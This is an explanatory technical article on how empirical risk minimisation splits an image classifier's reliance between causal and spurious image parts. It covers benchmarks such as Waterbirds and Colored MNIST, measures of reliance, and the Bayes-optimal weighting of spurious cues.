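# How standard training divides an image classifier's reliance between causal and spurious parts of the image

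## What are the causal and spurious parts of an image, and why can standard training use either?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. People collect pictures with the right labels attached, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its answers match those labels. Suppose the two labels are waterbird and landbird, and most waterbirds in the collection are swimming on a lake while most landbirds are sitting among trees. In a new photo of a gull in a forest, the gull's bill and plumage are evidence for "waterbird", but the trees are evidence for "landbird" because trees nearly always appeared with landbirds in the collection. The classifier's answer depends on how much weight it gives to each.

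The bird is the causal part of this picture, the content that determines the label and stays related to it when circumstances change. Many papers call this the "core" part. The forest is the spurious part, content that appears with a label in the training data but doesn't determine it. It is also called the "non-causal part" or a "shortcut".

### What standard training minimises

Standard training follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the parameters that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

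$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. An image enters this formula only through the model's output. No term marks some pixels as evidence and others as scenery. If one model recognises gulls by the bill and another by the lake, and both give the same probabilities on the training images, their losses are identical and nothing in the formula favours either.

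The background usually points to the wrong label for a few training images. The correlation strength, $p$, is the share of training images in which the spurious part points to the correct label. At $p$ = 95%, a rule based only on the background misclassifies one training image in twenty, so training can lower the loss further by also using the bird. But a large network can fit these exceptions without learning a rule that works on new ones, which weakens the pressure to use the bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained such a network on bird pictures with $p$ = 95%. It classified every training image correctly, but only 60.0% of the test images with the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

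At $p$ = 100%, a classifier can minimize the loss without using the bird, and how much it uses the bird after training varies. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trained networks on two kinds of data with this perfect correlation and tested them on images whose causal and spurious parts conflict. On the bird pictures, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, well above the near-zero score expected from a classifier that used only the background. On images that join a handwritten digit (the spurious part) to a photograph of a car or truck (the causal part), worst-combination accuracy was 0%. The split between causal and spurious parts therefore differed even though the objective and correlation strength were the same, but the comparison is not clean because only the bird network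 started from weights pretrained on a large photo collection.

ERM can also prefer a spurious variable when a causal one is fully available, as a small regression problem in Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), *Invariant Risk Minimization*, makes clear. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target is $Y = X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$. A third variable, $X_2 = Y$ plus noise of variance 1, is an effect of the target. The least-squares prediction from both variables is

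$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2 .$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the cause $X_1$ gets a weight of about 0.09 and the effect $X_2$ about 0.91, because $X_2$ is the less noisy copy of $Y$. These weights give the best possible prediction as long as $X_2$ keeps its relation to $Y$. If something outside the system sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction changes with it, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is unaffected.

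### The causal diagram

Why does the background go with the label at all, if it does not determine it? The usual answer is a diagram of how the data came about. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, draw it with two hidden variables, a causal one $C$ (roughly, what kind of bird this is) and a non-causal one $S$ (what kind of place). Each gives rise to something visible: $\tilde{C}$, the bird in the picture, and $\tilde{S}$, the scenery. The image combines $\tilde{C}$ and $\tilde{S}$, while the label depends on $\tilde{C}$ alone. A common cause $E$ influences both hidden variables, which leaves an indirect path between scenery and label:

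$$\tilde{S} \leftarrow S \leftarrow E \rightarrow C \rightarrow \tilde{C} \rightarrow Y$$

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues identify $E$ mainly with selection bias, meaning how people chose the pictures. In the standard example, from Arjovsky and colleagues, most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape. One can cut the path either by balancing the data so that every background is equally common with every label, which removes the influence of $E$, or by pasting in a different background and leaving the bird unchanged. After either step, the background no longer predicts the label.

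The diagram is a simplification. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs variants of one dataset of coloured digits in which colour and label become correlated in different ways: through a confounder, through the label itself, or through selective inclusion of images. For a network trained by ERM, the variants are much alike because colour predicts the label in each. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which studies what networks use in photographs of everyday objects, includes a similar diagram and calls it incomplete because it ignores other confounding factors.

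### What the word "causal" leaves out

In this literature, "causal" nearly always means "what defines the label". *Salient ImageNet* explicitly defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object's definition, such as limbs for "dog", and spurious attributes as those that only tend to occur with the object. This definition is workable but much weaker than the ordinary sense of causation.

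For one thing, it leaves out the direction of cause and effect. The pixels in a photograph do not cause the bird to be a gull. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue in which two fictional students disagree about this. One cites the view that recognising handwritten digits is "anticausal", because the digit the writer had in mind causes the pixels. The other replies that a person produced the label by looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label. The diagram above follows the second view, which fits bird photographs well enough but fits badly when the input is an X-ray and the label comes from a biopsy.

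The link between a spurious feature and the label can have a real cause. Gulls live near water, and hummingbirds visit feeders. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), which concedes that a proper definition is difficult, uses the feeder as its example: a feeder in the picture does not imply a hummingbird, and the harm arises when the feeder alone is enough to trigger that label. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. That judgement is about the world outside the dataset, so training data alone cannot always settle whether a feature is spurious, as Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues note in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). Which part of an image is spurious also depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background of the bird pictures, and in that task the lake is the causal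 part and the bird the spurious one.

### Spurious parts and spurious attributes

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues distinguish spurious parts from spurious attributes. A spurious part is a region of the image other than the labelled object, such as the background or a second object. A spurious attribute is a property of the labelled object itself, such as the colour of a digit when the task is to read its shape.

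Attribution maps can separate the causal and spurious parts of an image only when the two occupy different locations. These maps, of which class activation maps are the best-known kind, give each location one score for its contribution to the model's output. They can show that the score lies on the lake rather than the bird, but they cannot separate a digit's shape from its colour, because both occupy the same pixels.

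In some tasks, spurious cues lie both outside and inside the causal region. When the label is hair colour and the spurious cue is gender, much of the evidence for gender lies in the face, which is separate from the hair. But the hair itself also differs in more than colour. Counts of portraits in the supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* imply that 46% of blond people have wavy hair, against 29% of the others, and that 0.6% of blond people are bald or wear a hat, against 8%. The amount of hair in the picture therefore predicts its colour, and a spatial map cannot separate the two because they occupy the same pixels.

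### Five test beds

Most experiments on the split use a handful of datasets in which someone knows, and often controls, the spurious cue.

Sagawa and colleagues made *Waterbirds* by cutting birds out of photographs along hand-drawn outlines and pasting them onto oceans and lakes or onto bamboo and broadleaf forests, with 95% of each class on its matching background. The training set has 4,795 images.

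*Dominoes* images join a small CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten MNIST digit. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used such images, and all four networks it tested relied on the digit alone. Pagliardini and colleagues joined cars and trucks to the digits 0 and 1, with digit and vehicle equally predictive. Their ERM model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, when the digits were random. Later papers lowered the correlation to different values, so a result on "Dominoes" is hard to interpret without its $p$. Papers also express the correlation differently. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, write "spurious strength 0%" for digits that carry no information, which corresponds to $p$ = 50% for two equally common classes.

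*CelebA* is a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour the label and gender the spurious attribute. The correlation between the two was already in the photographs. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

*MetaShift* sorts ordinary photographs by the context in which the object appears, and its name is used for two different cat-versus-dog tasks. In the first, from Liang and Zou (2022), the cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, and cats outdoors and dogs indoors make up 12%, 6% or 1% of 1,700 training images. In the second, the training cats appear with sofas or beds, the training dogs appear with benches or bikes, and the test pictures show shelves. *HSFM* (2026) lists 611 such cats and 512 such dogs for training. The cue always matches the label in those images, so $p$ is in effect 100%, and the test context is new for both classes.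 Accuracy depends heavily on which contexts are used in training. When Liang and Zou kept the training cats fixed and changed only the training dogs, accuracy on dogs near shelves was 84.4% if the training dogs came with cabinets and beds, and 24.0% if they came with boats and surfboards. The second score is far below chance, as one would expect if the classifier had learned to treat an indoor scene as evidence for "cat".

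In *Colored MNIST*, by Arjovsky and colleagues, a classifier must tell whether a digit is below 5. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and only 10% of the test set. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test set. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, so even a Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible expected error on that distribution, would use it.

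| Test bed | Label | Spurious cue | Kind of cue | $p$ in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land behind the bird | part | 95% |
| Dominoes | car or truck | digit 0 or 1 | part | 100% in Pagliardini and colleagues; 95%, 99% and 100% in Kirichenko and colleagues; 90% in Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender, and with it hair volume | part and attribute | not set by design |
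| MetaShift, scenes | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | part | 88%, 94% or 99% |
| MetaShift, objects | cat or dog | sofa and bed, or bench and bike | part | 100% |
| Colored MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green | attribute | 80% and 90% |

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Each combination of label and spurious attribute forms a group, so Waterbirds has four. The spurious part agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four numbers but assign them to the groups differently, which conflicts with the original paper's statement that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.) Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where that accuracy is lowest.

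A classifier can fail on a small group with almost no effect on its average accuracy. The counts below are invented for 1,000 test images, with groups in roughly the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 760 | 752 | 98.9% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 190 | 184 | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 40 | 28 | 70.0% |
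| Waterbird on land (minority) | 10 | 4 | 40.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 968 | 96.8% |

The classifier is right on 96.8% of all images but wrong on most waterbirds on land. If it had missed all ten of them, its average accuracy would have dropped by only 0.4 percentage points. Real results are similar. The ERM models trained by Sagawa and colleagues averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%.

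Averages from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the mix of groups in the test set. The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data when they compute the average. Without that weighting, the invented classifier above would average about 81% on an evenly split test set. Liang and Zou report unweighted averages on a balanced test set, and the problem does show in those averages. As the minority share of the training data fell from 12% to 1%, ERM's average accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.9% and its worst-group accuracy from 71.5% to 56.2%. Their ERM code draws minority images more often than plain ERM would, so these figures probably overstate plain ERM's accuracy.

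## How can one measure how much a model relies on each part?

A model relies on a part of the image to the extent that its output depends on that part. The direct way to measure reliance is to change one part, leave the rest alone and record how the output changes. Measures differ in what they replace the old content with and in whether they record the model's final decisions or the scores behind them. A worked example below shows that, depending on these choices, the same classifier can appear to use only the background or only the bird.

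### Test images on which the two parts agree or conflict

The simplest approach leaves each image as it is and sorts the test set. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call images from the majority groups congruent and images from the minority groups incongruent. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds,

$$\Delta = A_{\text{congruent}} - A_{\text{incongruent}},$$

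is 0 for a classifier that ignores the background and 1 for a two-class classifier that uses nothing else. In the invented Waterbirds counts of the previous section, the classifier is right on 936 of 950 majority images and 32 of 50 minority images, so the gap is 98.5% − 64.0% = 34.5 percentage points. Chew and Wang also pool all minority images in this way. The pooled figure can never be lower than worst-group accuracy, which is 40% in the same example, so the two are not interchangeable.

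This measure needs a group label for every test image, and the gap can have other causes. Portraits of blond men may differ from portraits of blond women in age or lighting as well as gender. Composite images avoid that problem, since one can paste the same bird onto both backgrounds, but they have other problems. The best-known conflict test, for example, combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of contour, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage because it covers more area.

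Testing a model on images with conflicting cues also shows only which cue it follows. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this "cue preference" in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* and distinguish it from how much a model depends on each cue to recognize ordinary images.

### Shuffling one feature across the test set

Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when one feature no longer carries information about the label. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply it to coloured digits that also have a small watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. To measure reliance on colour, they shuffle the colours among the test images and leave digits and watermarks in place. For a feature $j$ and test set $D$,

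$$I_j = A(D) - A(D_{\text{shuffled } j}).$$

Every colour stays as common as it was, so the loss comes from breaking the link between colour and label. Marty and colleagues also build test sets in which only one of the three features predicts the label. Accuracy on such a set measures how well the model does when that feature alone is informative.

The importance $I_j$ depends on the test data as well as the model. Suppose there are two equally common colours, colour matches the label in 90% of test images, and the model uses colour alone. Shuffling the colours lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%, so complete reliance gives an importance of 40 percentage points. If colour matched the label in 60% of the images, the same model's importance for colour would be 10 points. Shuffling also requires a way to redraw each image with a new value of the feature, which is easy for generated digits and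 hard for photographs.

### The reliance score and shortcut bias

Hermann and colleagues wanted a score that would also tell justified use of a spurious feature from excessive use. They generate each input from two numbers, $z_s$ for the spurious feature and $z_c$ for the causal one, and the sign of each number points to one of two classes. In the version with images, the colour of a circle carries $z_s$ and the colour of a square carries $z_c$. After training, they probe the model with $n = 900$ combinations on an even grid and record each decision $\hat{y}_i$:

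$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

The first sum is large when the decisions follow the spurious feature and the second when they follow the causal one. A model that uses only the spurious feature scores +1, and one that uses only the causal feature scores −1. (That range holds if the decisions are coded as 0 and 1. With −1 and +1, the coding the paper uses for labels, the factor would have to be $1/n$.)

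Four probes, one for each combination of signs, show how the score works. A model that answers 1 whenever $z_s$ is positive has sums of 2 and 0, so its score is $\frac{2}{4}(2-0) = 1$. A model that answers 1 only when both features are positive has sums of 1 and 1, so it scores 0. A model that gives the same answer to every probe also scores 0, so a score near zero can mean that the model uses both features equally or uses neither.

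Shortcut bias subtracts the reliance of the Bayes-optimal classifier:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

For these data, linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, finds the optimal classifier. If a network scores 0.1 and the optimal classifier scores −0.4, the bias is 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5. Such a network weights the two features nearly equally, although the statistics of the training data would justify much more weight on the causal one. Subtracting the optimal classifier's score lets Hermann and colleagues separate the effect of a feature's availability from that of its predictivity.

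This method requires knowing the optimal classifier and being able to produce any combination of features. For photographs of birds, Hermann and colleagues instead use accuracy on congruent and incongruent images, which they compare with the accuracy an optimal classifier would reach. The grid also gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so the score is a poor measure of how often the spurious feature determines the answer on typical images.

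### Swapping one part: the Core Effect Percentage

Decisions are a coarse record, because a swap that moves a probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the decision unchanged. The Core Effect Percentage (CEP) of Chew and Wang uses the outputs themselves. It takes an image $x$, replaces its causal part with the causal part of another image, and adds up the absolute changes in all outputs. It then does the same for the spurious part:

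$$E_{\text{core}}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x \text{ with a new causal part})\rVert_1, \qquad E_{\text{spu}}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x \text{ with a new spurious part})\rVert_1,$$

$$\text{CEP} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x) + E_{\text{spu}}(x)} \times 100\%.$$

Here are invented outputs for a photo of a waterbird on a lake.

| Image | Probability of waterbird | Probability of landbird |
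|---|---|---|
| Original: waterbird, lake | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Causal part swapped: landbird, lake | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Spurious part swapped: waterbird, forest | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Swapping the bird changes each probability by 0.60, so $E_{\text{core}} = 1.20$. Swapping the background changes each by 0.20, so $E_{\text{spu}} = 0.40$. The value for this image is 1.20 / 1.60 = 75%, and the model's CEP is the average of this value over many images. A value near 100% indicates reliance on the causal part, near 0% on the spurious part, and near 50% on both. In practice the maximum is a little below 100%; a network that Chew and Wang trained on Dominoes with uninformative digits scored 95.6%.

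The result depends on the replacement. If the new bird in the example were another waterbird and the probabilities moved only to 0.88 and 0.12, $E_{\text{core}}$ would be 0.04 and the value for the image would fall from 75% to 9%, even though the model is the same. With ten equally common classes, a randomly chosen donor image comes from a different class nine times in ten, but with two classes only half the time, so CEP values from different datasets are not directly comparable. The result also depends on the model output used. The 75% in the example becomes 69% when computed from log-odds instead of probabilities. CEP averages ratios, so an image on which both swaps have little effect counts as much as one on which both have a large effect.

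Swapping also requires a clear boundary between the parts. In Dominoes, this is the line between the two halves of the image. In a photograph of a bird, someone has to outline the bird and fill the hole left by removing it.

### Adding noise to one region of a photograph

For ordinary photographs, it is easier to damage a part than to replace it. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, add random noise to either the causal or the spurious region and measure accuracy on the damaged images. With a mask $\tilde{c}$ that is 1 in the causal region and 0 elsewhere, and Gaussian noise $z$, the two versions of an image are

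$$x + \sigma\, z \odot (1 - \tilde{c}) \quad \text{(noise on the spurious region)}, \qquad x + \sigma\, z \odot \tilde{c} \quad \text{(noise on the causal region)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\sigma = 0.25$. Accuracy on the first version is the "core accuracy" $a_C$, since mainly the causal part is still intact, and accuracy on the second is the "spurious accuracy" $a_S$. A model that withstands noise well will have high values of both and a small gap between them, whatever it relies on. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible at that average accuracy:

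$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}.$$

They call the result Relative Core Sensitivity (RCS). One of their ERM networks had a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1%, a gap of 39.9 points. The average is 32.1%, so the largest possible gap is 64.1 points, and RCS is 39.9 / 64.1, or about 0.62.

A network may react to noise in a region even if it ignored the scenery that was there before, because noise is itself new content. The method's assumption that noise in an unused region has no effect is therefore not quite right. The masks are another weak point. Singla and colleagues derive them from the activations of a second network, with crowdworkers judging which features belong to the object. The raw masks often missed part of the object, so the researchers enlarged them. Such masks closely resemble class activation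 maps, so this measure is a less independent standard for judging those maps than a swap along a known boundary.

A further difficulty is that a loss of accuracy reflects both how much the model used the damaged content and how much useful content the damage destroyed. Work on shape and texture shows how much this can matter. Burgert and colleagues found that a standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, and concluded that it relied mainly on local shape. Jiang and colleagues put the two kinds of damage on a common scale,

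$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{original}}},$$

where $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, computed from fixed image statistics. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from distorted shape, which reverses the conclusion. They had also replaced the shuffled pieces with a smoother distortion, so the common scale may not be the only reason for the reversal. Noise on a bird and noise on the larger area around it raise the same problem, and RCS does not correct for it.

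### One classifier under five measures

A hypothetical classifier computes the score $2b + 3g$, where $b$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $g$ is +1 for water and −1 for land. It answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. In the test set, the two classes are equally common and $p$ = 95%. Each CEP swap brings in a part from the other class. Noise wipes out a region completely, setting its term to 0.

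| Measure | Result | Apparent reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on congruent and incongruent images | 100% and 0% | background only |
| Permutation importance | background 45 points, bird 0 | background only |
| Reliance score | +1 | background only |
| CEP, computed from the score | 40% | both, the background somewhat more |
| Relative Core Sensitivity | +1 | bird only |

These results are all correct. When the two parts conflict, the background outweighs the bird, so measures based on decisions under conflict detect only reliance on the background. When noise removes the background, the model always answers correctly from the bird alone, and RCS reaches its maximum. Real networks are less clear-cut, but the example shows why a figure for reliance means little without knowing which intervention was used to measure it. Accuracy on incongruent images matters if one expects misleading backgrounds,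 and accuracy under noise matters if one expects unreadable ones.

### Using a feature and encoding it

All of these measures, applied to a model's final output, show what the model uses. The usual way to test whether its internal representation contains a feature at all is to train a decoder, also called a probe. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, freeze a network, take the activations of one layer, and train a single linear layer to predict a feature such as colour or shape from them. High accuracy means that the activations contain the feature in an easily readable form. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the feature is absent, since a linear decoder can miss information stored nonlinearly.

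High decoding accuracy does not show that a model uses the decoded information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and whose three internal units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A decoder can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output. Hermann and Lampinen could even decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network with random weights.

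A decoder may also pick up something that merely correlates with its target, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns. The risk is high here because bird and background are correlated by design. A decoder trained on such images to find the bird may detect the background instead, so its training images should pair birds and backgrounds at random.

Medical imaging networks that encode an attribute equally well can differ greatly in how much they use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, some on data in which age was correlated with the diagnosis and some on balanced data. Among networks from which a decoder could read age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed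 by about 47% per decade of patient age in those trained on correlated data and by 1.6% in those trained on balanced data. To test for use, Brown and colleagues retrained the network many times while pushing it to encode more or less information about age, and checked whether the performance difference across ages changed with the encoding. This method gives more evidence about a family of networks than about any single one.

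CEP can address either question. CEP computed on the output measures how much the model uses each part of the image. Chew and Wang also compute it on internal features, where it shows which part of the image each feature responds to, whether or not the output depends on that feature.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, connect the two questions by splitting a network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. They train one network on skewed data, in which the spurious part predicts the label, and one on clean data, in which it does not. They also train a new classifier on clean data to go with the skewed extractor. If $e$ is the error rate on clean test images, with the classifier's training data as the first subscript and the extractor's as the second, then

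$$e_{\text{skew,skew}} - e_{\text{clean,clean}} = \underbrace{(e_{\text{skew,skew}} - e_{\text{clean,skew}})}_{\text{due to the classifier}} + \underbrace{(e_{\text{clean,skew}} - e_{\text{clean,clean}})}_{\text{due to the extractor}}.$$

Suppose the error rate is 40% for the skewed network, 15% for the skewed extractor with the new classifier, and 10% for the clean network. The new classifier removes 25 of the 30 points of added error, so the skewed extractor had encoded the causal information and the old classifier had used it poorly. The other 5 points reflect causal information that the skewed extractor no longer supplies in usable form. One could also train a classifier on skewed data for the clean extractor, which may divide the 30 points differently.

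## How much should a classifier use the spurious part, given the strength of the correlation?

If the background carries information about the label that the bird doesn't, even the Bayes-optimal classifier for the training distribution uses it, so a network that relies on the background has not necessarily learned badly. The baseline for judging a trained network is how much this optimal classifier relies on the background, which can be calculated by hand for two simple cues.

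### Two cues that are independent given the label

Suppose each photo contains two cues. The causal cue $c$ is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and it matches the label with probability $a$. It can be wrong because the bird is blurred or half hidden, or because someone mislabelled the photo. The spurious cue $s$ is +1 if the background is water and −1 if it is land, and it matches the label with probability $p$. The two classes are equally common, and within each class the two cues' errors are independent.

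A bird that looks like a waterbird is $a/(1-a)$ times as likely in a photo labelled "waterbird" as in one labelled "landbird", and a water background is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely. By Bayes' rule these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid c,s)}{P(\text{landbird}\mid c,s)} = c\,\log\frac{a}{1-a} + s\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best decision is the sign of this sum. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) traces the rule to 1982 work on weighting experts' votes. If one class is more common, its log-odds enter the sum as a constant.

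Here is the rule at work for a causal cue with $a$ = 85%.

| | $p$ = 80% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the causal cue | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Weight of the spurious cue | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Decision when the cues conflict | follows the bird | follows the background |
| Accuracy on majority images | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy on minority images | 85% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 90% |

At $p$ = 80%, the bird outweighs the background whenever the two conflict, so the classifier makes the same decisions as if the background were absent. At $p$ = 90%, the background outweighs the bird, so the classifier gets every minority image wrong, but its overall accuracy is five points higher. No classifier restricted to these two cues can do better on the training distribution.

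The most accurate rule switches from following the bird to following the background at $p = a$. With only two binary cues, this rule is no more accurate than the better cue alone, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows for two voters. But standard training minimises a loss that also depends on confidence, so the weaker cue still helps. At $p$ = 80%, the optimal classifier gives its answer a probability of 95.8% when the cues agree and 58.6% when they conflict. Its average log loss is 0.32, compared with 0.42 for a classifier that uses only the bird. As long as the causal cue is imperfect, using the background lowers the expected loss at any $p$ above 50%.

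The size of the change also depends on the measure. Between the two columns, the accuracy gap between majority and minority images rises from 0 to 100 points, while the Core Effect Percentage, computed from log-odds with parts swapped in from the other class, falls only from 56% to 44%.

The abrupt switch happens because the cues are yes-or-no. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) treats cues that vary in degree. Each cue is a normally distributed number with variance 1 and a mean of $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ depending on the class, and the optimal weights are proportional to the two values of $\mu$. A very clear bird can then outweigh a vague background, and vice versa. If the causal cue alone is right 85% of the time and the spurious cue alone 80%, the classifier that combines them is right 90.9% of the time. If the spurious correlation reverses after training, its accuracy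 falls to 61%, or to 37% if the spurious cue had been right 90% of the time. With yes-or-no cues, the same reversals leave accuracy at 85% and 10%.

The independence assumption matters more. If the two numbers have correlation $r$ within each class, the optimal weight of the spurious one is proportional to $\mu_s - r\mu_c$, and that of the causal one to $\mu_c - r\mu_s$. Hermann and colleagues use $r$ = 0.6 in their generated data, with a causal feature that is right 90% of the time. A spurious feature that is right 85% of the time should then get about 0.4 times the weight of the causal one, compared with 0.8 times under independence. One that is right about 78% of the time should get no weight, although it still predicts the label well. The justified reliance therefore depends on both how strongly the spurious part correlates with the label and how much information it adds to the causal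 part.

### When the causal part determines the label

As $a$ approaches 100%, the causal cue's weight grows without limit, while the spurious cue's weight stays finite for any $p$ below 100%. If the causal cue is perfect, the background no longer affects even the probabilities. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that if the label is a function of the causal feature, the rest of the image adds no information about the label once that feature is known, so the best predictor for the training distribution remains the best when the spurious correlation changes. They count Waterbirds and CelebA among such tasks, and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls the combination of a perfect causal feature and an imperfect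 spurious one a canonical case.

In such a task, any reliance on the spurious part must come from the finite sample, the model or the training algorithm. Puli and colleagues showed such reliance in a linear model trained on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number gave the label exactly, another, ten times as large, matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, where the correlation was reversed. In *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), networks trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples eventually learned a perfectly predictive causal feature even at $p$ = 99%, though strong correlations slowed them down.

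The limiting case also contradicts a theorem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) that ERM will use spurious features unless the training distribution contains no spurious correlations. The proof assumes that using a correlated feature lowers the expected loss, which is true only if the feature helps predict the label beyond what the causal part already provides.

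The argument does not apply at $p$ = 100%, where the cues never conflict. It also requires that a classifier can read the causal part perfectly, and even small reading errors can change the conclusion. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1. In the two-cue model, the classifier with the lowest expected error would therefore label a bird on land a waterbird only if the bird looks like one and $a$ exceeds 98.4%. With $a$ = 97%, it would call every bird on land a landbird, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Nobody knows the exact value of $a$ for real photographs, so a low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a network uses the background too much. Hermann and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 99%, varied the background's, and found that their network was far more sensitive to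 the background than an optimal classifier would be.

### Label noise in Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is designed so that the optimal classifier on the training data relies on colour, the spurious part. Arjovsky and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels and then chose each digit's colour based on the resulting label, so colour carries information about the flips that the digit's shape does not. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and colour does so 85% of the time when averaged over the two training sets, so the optimal log-odds weights are 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour.

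Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to these two bits and computed the optimal predictions. When digit and colour conflict, the class indicated by colour is correct 65% of the time. A classifier that follows colour in every conflict is 85% accurate on the training distribution and 10% accurate on the test set.

The ERM network's training accuracy of 87.4% is above the 85% that any rule could achieve on new images from the same distribution, so it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. If it recognised the digits perfectly, its test accuracy of 17.1% implies that it followed the digit in about 11% of conflicts, slightly more often than the optimal classifier would. The digits were recognisable, since a network trained on greyscale copies reached 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% ceiling. ERM's failure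 on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that neural networks are biased towards colour. A method that does better on the test set has to give up accuracy on the training distribution, which requires a reason from outside that distribution to rely less on colour.

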